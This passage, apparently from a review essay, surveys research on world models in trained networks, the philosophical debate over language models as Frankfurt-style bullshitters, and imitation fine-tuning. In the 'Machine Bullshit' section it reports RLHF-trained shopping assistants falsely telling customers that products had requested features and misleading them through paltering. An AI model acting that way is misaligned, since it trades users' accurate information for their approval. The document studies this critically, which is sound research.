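- *Compression* takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both. The test samples 30 continuations from the network after the first route, then checks that the network gives every direction in them a probability above 1% after the second. A single failure fails the pair.
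- *Distinction* takes two routes that end in different states. It checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal after only one of them, and accepts them only there.

They applied the same measures to Li and colleagues' Othello networks, including one trained on about 112,000 championship games. The last column of the table shows how often the finished route or game was valid when they replaced one move in ten with a random legal one.

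| Training data | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid with 10% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest taxi routes | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Random taxi routes | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

Networks trained on random behaviour did far better than those trained on skilled behaviour. Experts and shortest routes visit few of the possible positions, so a network can predict them without learning what happens in the other positions, which is where a detour takes it. The network trained on random routes had many indirect routes in its training data, and it began to fail only when many of its directions were overridden. When Vafa and colleagues overrode 75% of them, 74% of its routes were valid with random detours and 51% were valid when each detour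 was the direction the network rated least likely.

They also drew the street map implied by that network's outputs. Their algorithm took 6,400 routes and added a false street only when it could not fit a route to the real ones. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the result.

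The compression score of 0.50 is less damning than it looks, because the test is so strict. Suppose every sampled continuation has the same independent chance p of failing. Half the pairs will pass when

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.5,

which gives a p of about 2.3%. Real failures probably cluster in difficult pairs, but a network could fail half of these tests while being consistent on nearly every continuation.

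### A good map, badly read

Later work suggests that the random-walk network was partly undertrained. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the same routes for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary next-token training, compression was 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when random detours replaced 75% of the directions. When the network was also trained to predict its own next internal state, compression rose to 0.71 and valid routes under detours rose to 95%.

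*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several directions at once improved compression but made distinction slightly worse.

In the most direct reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the original random-walk network. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. Using probes, they could also recover where each street led for 89% of the legal moves at intersections the probes had not been fitted on. To test whether the network used this map, they edited its activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, one step from the destination. The network's next direction was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes with the edit, and in none without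 it.

They trace the bad routes to errors in locating the taxi on the map. The network has to fit a direction for each of more than 4,500 intersections into 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among these directions lies in only 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the taxi is on a long route and still far from its destination, a situation the training data almost never contained, the signal for its true position weakens. The signal for a similar intersection can then become stronger, and the network chooses a move that would be legal there.

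Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the activations encoded the taxi's correct intersection after both routes. The errors came later, along the difficult continuations. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position during the test, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Poor localisation is therefore part of the problem, but the remaining gap is large enough that there may be other causes.

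So the strange map drawn from the outputs was not the map inside the network. For the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, however, the original verdict holds up better. By the same test, only 13% to 17% of their intersections could be read reliably, and probes recovered at most 24% of their streets. (Vafa and colleagues' own probe had found the current intersection in over 90% of cases even for these networks, so the size of the deficit depends on the method.)

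Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations. If the network confuses two of them, its next direction is usually legal anyway. This makes the network more robust, but a test that checks only whether each turn is legal will miss most of the confusions.

### Orbits without Newton's law

The taxi networks at least had a single correct map to learn. In physics, more than one theory can predict the same observations. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would make the same step. Their experiment went as follows:

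1. They simulated planets moving around suns in 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict each next position.
2. They confirmed that it predicted new orbits well. Its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999.
3. They fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at some points and testing it on others.
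4. They ran a symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to find what law best described the forces it predicted.

The true law is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn this law. Instead, the predicted forces were inaccurate, and the search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

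Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, since a search for a formula will fit the noise in poor predictions, and the noise differs between samples. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. But the network also predicted forces badly in our own solar system, and that failure is harder to explain away because Vafa and colleagues had rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass didn't matter.

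Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the problem to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the encoding did not indicate that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had learned only a rough spatial map, in which a circular orbit broke up into four clumps.

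Liu and colleagues trained networks on simpler orbits using continuous coordinates, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. What these networks learned depended on how far back they could look:

| Positions the network could see | Fit of probes for force (R²) | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

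With a long history, the network represented the ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two positions it represented the force, as Newton did. The second result is close to inevitable. For short time steps, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something very like the force to predict the third.

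The long-history result matters more for the convergence argument. That network had a coherent model, and it made better predictions than the Newtonian one because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Accurate prediction therefore favoured a model that was right about orbits but less useful for other questions about gravity.

### When prediction requires a model

Prediction seems to produce a world model when a network can't predict well without one. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested this with artificial worlds of 1,024 states and a few actions that move between them. Each world obeyed a rule, such as that "right" undoes "left". They trained networks on 95% of the moves and tested them on the other 5%, which could be deduced from the training moves and the rule. If "left" leads from state 1 to state 2, then "right" must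 lead from 2 back to 1.

When the training sequences showed the state after every action, the networks learned them but did no better than chance on the held-out moves, except in a trivial world where two actions were identical. Making the networks and worlds larger didn't help. Detkov and Thomson then hid the intermediate states, so the network had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. Average accuracy on the held-out moves rose to 96% for three kinds of rule, but both methods failed on a fourth kind, in which repeating an action several times returns to the start. Networks were also much worse at longer inferences. One scored 95% on moves that followed directly from the training data but 49% on moves that required inferring another unseen move first.

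This may help explain why Othello-GPT learned the board so well. Its training data contained only moves, so it had to infer the position from them, and the games were played at random, so they covered a huge variety of positions.

Even then, a network may keep only what its task requires. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned an Othello network to output the whole board. When the network's board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They then gave networks 100 positions with arbitrary labels, using the same label for identical boards, and looked at how the networks labelled new positions. The networks tended to group different boards with the same legal moves.

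Prior training on Othello raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%, so the network did have information about the rest of the board. But it did not reliably use that information when it had few examples of a new task.

A network with a partial model of the world can give the same answers to ordinary questions as one with a complete model. Legal moves, valid routes and accurate orbits all looked like evidence of understanding until researchers required detours or asked about forces. Someone who asks only typical questions will therefore accept answers from both kinds of network, and would learn more from unusual questions than from more of the same.

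### From closed worlds to language models

These experiments show that prediction alone can produce an internal model that a network uses, as it did in Othello-GPT, but that even excellent prediction doesn't guarantee a complete one. They can't show how often language models have good internal models of the subjects they discuss, because language models learn from different data. Their training text includes explanations as well as records of events, so they can learn Newton's law from a textbook instead of inferring it from orbits. But text also leaves out much of what happened and includes falsehoods, whereas every move in the Othello data was legal.

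Larger models don't consistently do better, either. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compared video-game models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger ones encoded the game's physical state more faithfully. But in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a smaller taxi network completed 96.7% of its test routes without an illegal turn, against 91.5% for the larger one, although their internal maps were about equally good. The kind of world also matters. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to simulate text environments. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 training examples in rule-based environments, but was still rising at 160,000 in one that imitated a wide range of software tools.

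A few of the studies tested language models directly, and their results resemble those from closed worlds. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 for compression, which measured whether it judged further statements the same way after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned models of up to 4 billion parameters on facts about renamed people. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" almost never named Vera as Dana's grandparent. Training on "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" raised accuracy on such questions to 73%. Neither wording taught the models to infer from a statement such as "Dana's parent is Ines" that Ines's child is Dana.

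Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the orbit experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025 and now well behind the best systems. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training data included a great deal about gravity. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the test may have measured whether the models would apply Newton's law without being told to, rather than whether they could.

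## Language models as bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense

A network can have accurate information about a subject and still produce answers that do not depend on it. Many philosophers think language models do something like this all the time. They call the output *bullshit*, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined in a 1986 essay as statements a speaker makes without regard to whether they are true. If they are right, models are designed to give convincing answers, which are correct only when the truth happens to be convincing.

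### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* compares the liar and the bullshitter, who both pretend to be telling the truth. The liar wants others to believe something he thinks is false, so he has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's intention is "neither to report the truth nor to conceal it", but he does conceal that he doesn't care which of his statements are true.

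Bullshit can therefore be true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is so, and the town may owe everything to its natural resources. He doesn't even care whether the audience believes the compliment, as long as they think he is sincere. He would still be bullshitting if the compliment turned out to be true.

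The difference between lying and bullshitting matters to anyone who wants to learn from the speaker. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who wants to pass for an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. When he claims three hours, a listener who knows about the habit can infer that he slept for longer. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and says three because it is a low number, the listener can't infer anything about how long he slept.

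### The case against ChatGPT

The Language Log post takes its title from *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), which set off much of the recent debate. The paper defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and distinguishes two kinds. *Hard bullshit*, the kind in Frankfurt's main account, is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. *Soft bullshit* is produced without that intention, for example by someone who talks for the sake of talking and has no wish to seem well informed.

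Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, they come from its developers, who designed it to produce text that readers can't tell from human writing. Likely text will often be true, since people are right more often than chance. But they point out that human bullshitters are often right too, because a degree of truth makes bullshit more convincing.

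"ChatGPT is bullshit" makes a more tentative case that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. It argues that training, which resembles artificial selection, has given ChatGPT the function of imitating a human speaker. If that function amounts to an intention, then ChatGPT intends to pass for something with beliefs and goals, and so misleads its readers about what it is doing. The paper concedes that this depends on controversial views about minds. In either case, it argues against calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests faulty perception, whereas a model produces false statements by the same process as true ones.

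The argument that a model without intentions can't care about truth doesn't settle whether its answers depend on the facts, which is what a reader needs to know. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock can't care about truth either, and reply that a rock, unlike ChatGPT, does not produce text that looks like assertion. But a talking thermometer does produce something like assertions, and because it has no intentions, it is by their reasoning indifferent to the temperature it announces. The announcement still depends on the temperature, and someone deciding whether to wear a coat can rely on it.

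### From the training objective to the trained network

The argument from design infers what the trained network does from what training rewards. Landes makes the same inference more quickly, arguing that a model only predicts likely next words, so when it names the capital of Canada, rightly or wrongly, "there's nothing there to do the caring".

A network can learn to track things that its training objective ignores. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, but it learned to compute the positions of the discs and use them in its predictions. Similarly, natural selection favors reproduction rather than accurate eyesight, yet many animals see very well. Rewarding only correct answers also doesn't guarantee that a network will track the truth, since it might learn the quirks of the answer key instead.

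Hicks and colleagues could accept this and reply that they never denied that models are often accurate. It then matters why a model gives a particular answer. The network may lack the relevant fact, or it may encode the fact but produce an answer that depends on something else, such as what the reader hopes to hear. Frankfurt's bullshitter could be in either position. An experimenter can test whether the answer depends on the fact by changing the fact while keeping the reader's hopes and the plausible answers the same. If the answer changes to match the fact, the network is not indifferent to it, regardless of what its training objective rewarded.

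OpenAI also trained ChatGPT with RLHF after pretraining, but Hicks and colleagues explain its behaviour mainly by next-word prediction. *The Polite Liar* (2025) offers a definition that fits RLHF better than pretraining. It counts as bullshit any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy, which allows for "bullshit without bullshitter". This definition describes the reward rather than what the network learns, though, and a network with careful raters could still come to track the truth.

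Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that earlier replies to Hicks and colleagues missed their argument or met only part of it, and answers it with philosophical theories of function. One of these, Larry Wright's 1973 theory, holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. If training kept certain weights because they helped a network predict factual text, then on Wright's theory tracking those facts would be part of the weights' function. Hicks and colleagues appeal to selection to argue that ChatGPT has the function of imitating a speaker, but the same process could also have given it the function of tracking facts.

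### What would stop a model from bullshitting

Fisher agrees that models can bullshit but denies that they have to. She doubts that Frankfurt's account applies to them directly, because a machine without a mind is not a speaker, just as the wind does not say "shhh" when it whistles through the trees. She therefore defines *mindless bullshitting* by a procedure instead of the speaker's attitude, as answering a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true.

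A model stops bullshitting in this sense when something checks its statements before the reader sees them. A second program might compare a draft with published sources and flag whatever doesn't match. Or the model might pass the question to a search tool, or to a system such as Wolfram Alpha that computes the answer. This holds even if the answer is false or the sources are poor. Someone who repeats a mistake from a poor encyclopedia is not bullshitting, and Fisher treats models in the same way. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers would therefore often not be bullshitting.

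It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it has checked anything. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT supplied one, set in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major emerging soaked and smiling. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the event. Fisher first thought ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but other users could still get false stories from the same or similar prompts.

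Fisher's definition also doesn't specify what counts as assessing a statement. She assumes that ordinary next-word prediction involves no assessment, but a network might compute whether a statement is true while predicting the next word, and probe studies suggest that models encode some truths they do not output. An external check could be a formality if the model runs a search but its answer doesn't depend on the results.

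### Judging the output instead

Other critics prefer to judge a model by its output rather than by the process that produced it. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan raised against Hicks and colleagues in 2025. They argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Comparing models with human bullshitters also treats them as things that could care about truth. Finally, an account based on the process makes everything a model writes bullshit, including its good answers. Wyatt contrasts a ChatGPT list of five nonexistent philosophy articles with a referee's report from Claude that identifies real flaws in a draft paper. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues have to apply the word to both, and they accept that a model is bullshitting even when it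 is right.

Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. Such an assertion may still be connected to the truth, as an example from the philosopher Florian Cova shows. A tourist in Nice orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name misled the tourist, though an experienced diner could have guessed the dish from it.

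This definition classifies good answers more naturally, but it loses the distinction that made Frankfurt's account useful. Wyatt lists inaccuracy among the features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit, so a careful researcher's honest mistake can qualify along with an invented citation. Calling an answer bullshit then adds little to calling it wrong or useless, and doesn't help explain why wrong answers persuade people.

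Wyatt's account is more helpful because it treats being a *bullshitter* as a disposition that depends on context. Suppose someone asks two models when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. One model has only medical articles in its training data and was trained to always answer, so it will make up a year. The other has plenty of information about early American history and answers only when it has information on the topic, so it will probably get the year right.

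The medical model lacks the capability to give the right year, except by luck. But it might well be able to decline to answer, and it bullshits by answering anyway, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Bullshitting in this sense is a propensity, which is also the natural reading of Frankfurt, since his bullshitters could usually find out the truth if they tried. Hicks and colleagues instead make a claim about capability, writing that these programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth". The claim about propensity is easier to test. If it is right, changes in training or prompting should make a model bullshit more or less while its knowledge stays the same.

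### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a way to measure this. For each of a set of statements they record two things: p, the model's *belief*, meaning the probability it assigns to the statement when asked directly, and y, which is 1 if its answer to the user claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite. The index is

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|,

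where r is the point-biserial correlation, the ordinary correlation for cases in which one of the two variables takes only two values:

r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

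The table gives four sets of claims for the same four beliefs.

| Belief | Claims follow beliefs | One claim changed | Claims reversed | Always "true" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | true | true | false | true |
| 0.8 | true | true | false | true |
| 0.2 | false | true | true | true |
| 0.1 | false | false | true | true |
| r | 0.99 | 0.65 | −0.99 | undefined |
| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 | undefined |

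With one claim changed, the average beliefs are 0.63 and 0.10, so r is (0.53 / 0.354) × 0.433, or about 0.65. Reversing every claim leaves the index at 0.01, because the claims still depend on the beliefs. A consistent liar would score the same way, and a listener who knew the pattern could work out the truth, as with Landes's insomniac. An honest mistake also scores low, because the claims of a model that is confident and wrong still match its beliefs.

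The index is undefined for a model that answers "true" to everything, because there are no "false" answers whose beliefs can be averaged, yet such a model is as indifferent as a model can be. The index also ignores where a model draws the line between true and false. If a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and it claims that only the last is false, the index is exactly 0, even though the model has denied a statement it rates 80% likely. A perfectly honest model can also score above 0. If its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it calls a statement true whenever its belief is above 0.5, it scores about 0.13. The index is therefore better for comparing a model before and after some change than for deciding whether a particular model is a bullshitter.

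### A shopping assistant that learned to say yes

Liang and colleagues used the index in an experiment with a simulated online shop. A customer chooses among three products and can see only their prices. The customer wants a particular feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave, and asks the assistant which products have it. The assistant's prompt lists each product's features. The researchers varied whether this list marked the requested feature as present, absent or not specified for the cheapest product, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. This changed the facts while keeping the customer's wishes the same, as a test for indifference requires.

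They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and classified what it claimed about the feature. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

| Feature in the assistant's list | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF | Reported the list correctly, before RLHF | Reported the list correctly, after RLHF |
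| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Correct reports fell from an average of 71% to 44% across the three conditions. Satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of replies received the top rating. Llama-2-7b changed similarly. In one example, the list left out whether the cheapest microwave had a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the assistant pointed this out. After RLHF, it told the customer that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

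Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the claims followed the list, using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

The table also shows how much a customer could learn from the assistant's answers. The three conditions were equally common, so a customer who ignored the assistant and expected the feature would be right a third of the time. When the assistant claimed that the feature was present, it was right in 73% of cases before RLHF but only 39% after, so a "yes" had become almost uninformative. A "no" remained informative, since the feature was absent in 75% of such cases before RLHF and 79% after, but the assistant gave that answer in only 11% of replies, down from 27%.

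### Lost commitment or lost knowledge

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. They found that positive claims increased most where the model's belief, measured separately, was low. The table also supports their conclusion. Even after RLHF, the assistant claimed the feature most often when it was listed as present, less often when it was not specified, and least often when it was listed as absent. A model that had lost the information could not have produced that pattern.

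The same pattern suggests that "indifference" is too strong a word. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, offers a way to check. It converts each rate of saying yes into z, a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and subtracts:

sensitivity = z(yes when present) − z(yes when absent).

After RLHF, Llama-3-8b was somewhat less sensitive to the facts and much more inclined to say yes. Its sensitivity fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, where 0 would mean complete indifference. The midpoint of the two z values, which measures readiness to say yes, rose from about 0 to 1.2.

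The evidence about the model's beliefs is weaker. Liang and colleagues measured them by asking the model a multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature and taking the probability it gave to the first token of each possible answer. These probabilities are also outputs of the model, so RLHF could have changed them too. The question allowed only yes or no, and neither was right when the list did not specify the feature, so it is unclear what the model's "belief" means in those cases. A rise in the index does not by itself show that the model kept its knowledge, because the correlation falls whether the claims move away from the beliefs or the beliefs become noisier.

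The models were also unlikely to lose knowledge in this experiment, because the facts, such as a microwave's lack of a button, were in the prompt. The result therefore reveals little about facts that a model has to recall or work out, and Liang and colleagues accept that the index suits fairly simple tasks. The models were weak, too. Before the extra training, the assistant in the microwave example described $471 as slightly more than $566, which was a failure of competence rather than commitment.

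The reward matters most for the larger question. Customers could see only prices and gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so they had almost no chance of catching a false claim. Training on such ratings should produce more false claims whether the model has one underlying ability or two. Customers who gave their ratings after using the product would have rewarded something quite different. The experiment shows that training can raise approval while making a model's reports less accurate, so the two can be separated in training. It doesn't show that they depend on separate mechanisms, since a stronger tendency to say yes would produce the same results.

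### Misleading without saying anything false

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of rhetoric: empty phrases, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. All four became more common in the shop after RLHF, with increases ranging from 26.8% for weasel words to 57.8% for paltering. Paltering also became more harmful. Before RLHF, it lowered the value of the customer's decision by 0.49 on the study's scale, compared with 0.58 for an unverified claim. After RLHF, paltering lowered it by 0.89 and an unverified claim by 0.53.

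In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The product list showed a HEPA filter for a $302 model but did not specify the filter type of a $268 model. After RLHF, the assistant recommended the cheaper model as an option that "may meet your requirement" and never mentioned that the $302 model certainly did. Someone checking this reply against an answer key one sentence at a time could mark it correct. A measure of correctness has to count omissions, or a model could become more misleading with no loss of measured accuracy.

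These counts are less reliable than the table of claims. A language model did the counting, and people who labeled a sample of the replies barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model did match the majority human label in 70% to 90% of cases. Agreement was worst for weasel words, perhaps because words like "might" and "could", which the model's instructions gave as examples, also express honest doubt. The disagreement matters less for the claims about product features, which the researchers could check against a list.

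The behavior carried over only weakly to other tasks. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 kinds of assistant, the RLHF-trained model used each kind of rhetoric 8% to 10% more. On political questions, the increases were 4% to 10%.

Liang and colleagues also computed the index for two larger models on BullshitEval and got values close to the maximum, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These values deserve little weight, because the test used only cases with an unfavourable fact the assistant ought to disclose. A well-informed model's beliefs would hardly vary across such cases, leaving almost nothing for its claims to correlate with. The values also do not match the reported correlations of −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87 under the published formula.

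The effects of prompting are more informative. When the prompt told a model to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. Asking models to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, but reduced unverified claims in two of them. The counts have the weaknesses just described. But a prompt does not change a model's weights, so the models still had whatever they had learned about the world when they made more unverified claims.

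## Experiments that teach a model an expert's style

Fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, changes a model's weights. Researchers can fine-tune a weak model on a stronger model's answers and then measure which of the stronger model's qualities the weak one acquires. If style is easier for a network to learn than facts, the weak model should sound like the strong one well before it answers factual questions as accurately.

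### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned openly available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested claims like this by training their own imitators. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two LLaMA models (7 billion and 13 billion). Most of the training examples were ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, and the largest training set contained 150 million tokens.

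About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators scored no higher than the models they started from, and sometimes lower. Training them on more conversations didn't raise these scores.

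The imitators had learned how ChatGPT writes. The table compares a LLaMA model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | Before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
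| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Tone changed fastest. After 20 million tokens the imitator sounded authoritative in nearly every answer, although its test scores had not improved.

One prompt was a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE adjusts a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, according to the rewards that follow. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a network that estimates how good a situation is, which makes the adjustments less noisy. ChatGPT gave roughly this explanation. The best imitator copied the layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but got the differences wrong. It wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate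 critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. It also wrote that actor-critic methods "learn the policy and actor simultaneously", which a careful reader could have recognized as a mistake without knowing the subject, because the answer's first sentence had equated the two.

Gudibande and colleagues left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not review the answers reliably, and they suspect the workers also lacked the time or knowledge to catch many factual errors. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT, so the effect persisted with a more knowledgeable judge.

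### Examples that cover the content

The same researchers also tried a much narrower kind of imitation. They took ten questions and answers from Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions about things covered in Wikipedia, and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 more in the same vein. Models trained on these did improve:

| Training data | 7B model's score | 13B model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
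| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted examples closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation works for the tasks the examples cover well. Matching ChatGPT on every task would require examples covering all of them, which would take far more data than anyone had collected. Larger base models, by contrast, did better on all the benchmarks.

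These scores are weaker evidence of newly learned facts than they look. The benchmark gives credit only when an answer exactly matches the reference, so a model that puts the right name in a chatty paragraph can score zero. That may explain part of the drop after training on conversations, and the researchers suspect that conversational style clashes with the benchmarks. The targeted examples taught the models to reply in a few words and probably contained few of the tested facts, so some of the gain may have come from getting the models to state facts they had already learned.

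Raghavendra and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that fine-tuning can teach facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ends, and fine-tuned the model on one direct question about each. They then tested it on questions that required one more step. For example, after learning that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, the model had to name the father of the artist with that song. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%. In a copy first trained on multi-step questions about older material, it rose from 27% to 55%. Both models still made up details of the events, but they had clearly learned something they could not have learned from pretraining.

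Training on unfamiliar facts may also teach a model to guess, a worry that Gudibande and colleagues share with John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI. Each such example trains the model to answer confidently without any basis for the answer. On this view, imitating a model that has learned many more facts could make a weak model more prone to convincing errors.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

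*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why a little fine-tuning changes a model so much. Its *superficial alignment hypothesis* is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

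"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 750 of them from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 written by hand. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of leading systems. They rated its answers equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

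The result shows that training on 1,000 examples can produce answers people like. It is much weaker evidence about the model's knowledge, because Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on the kind of preference judgement that had made the ChatGPT imitators look capable.

Later tests with answer keys support part of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics, programming and multi-step questions kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law:

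P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", since a few examples fixed only the format.

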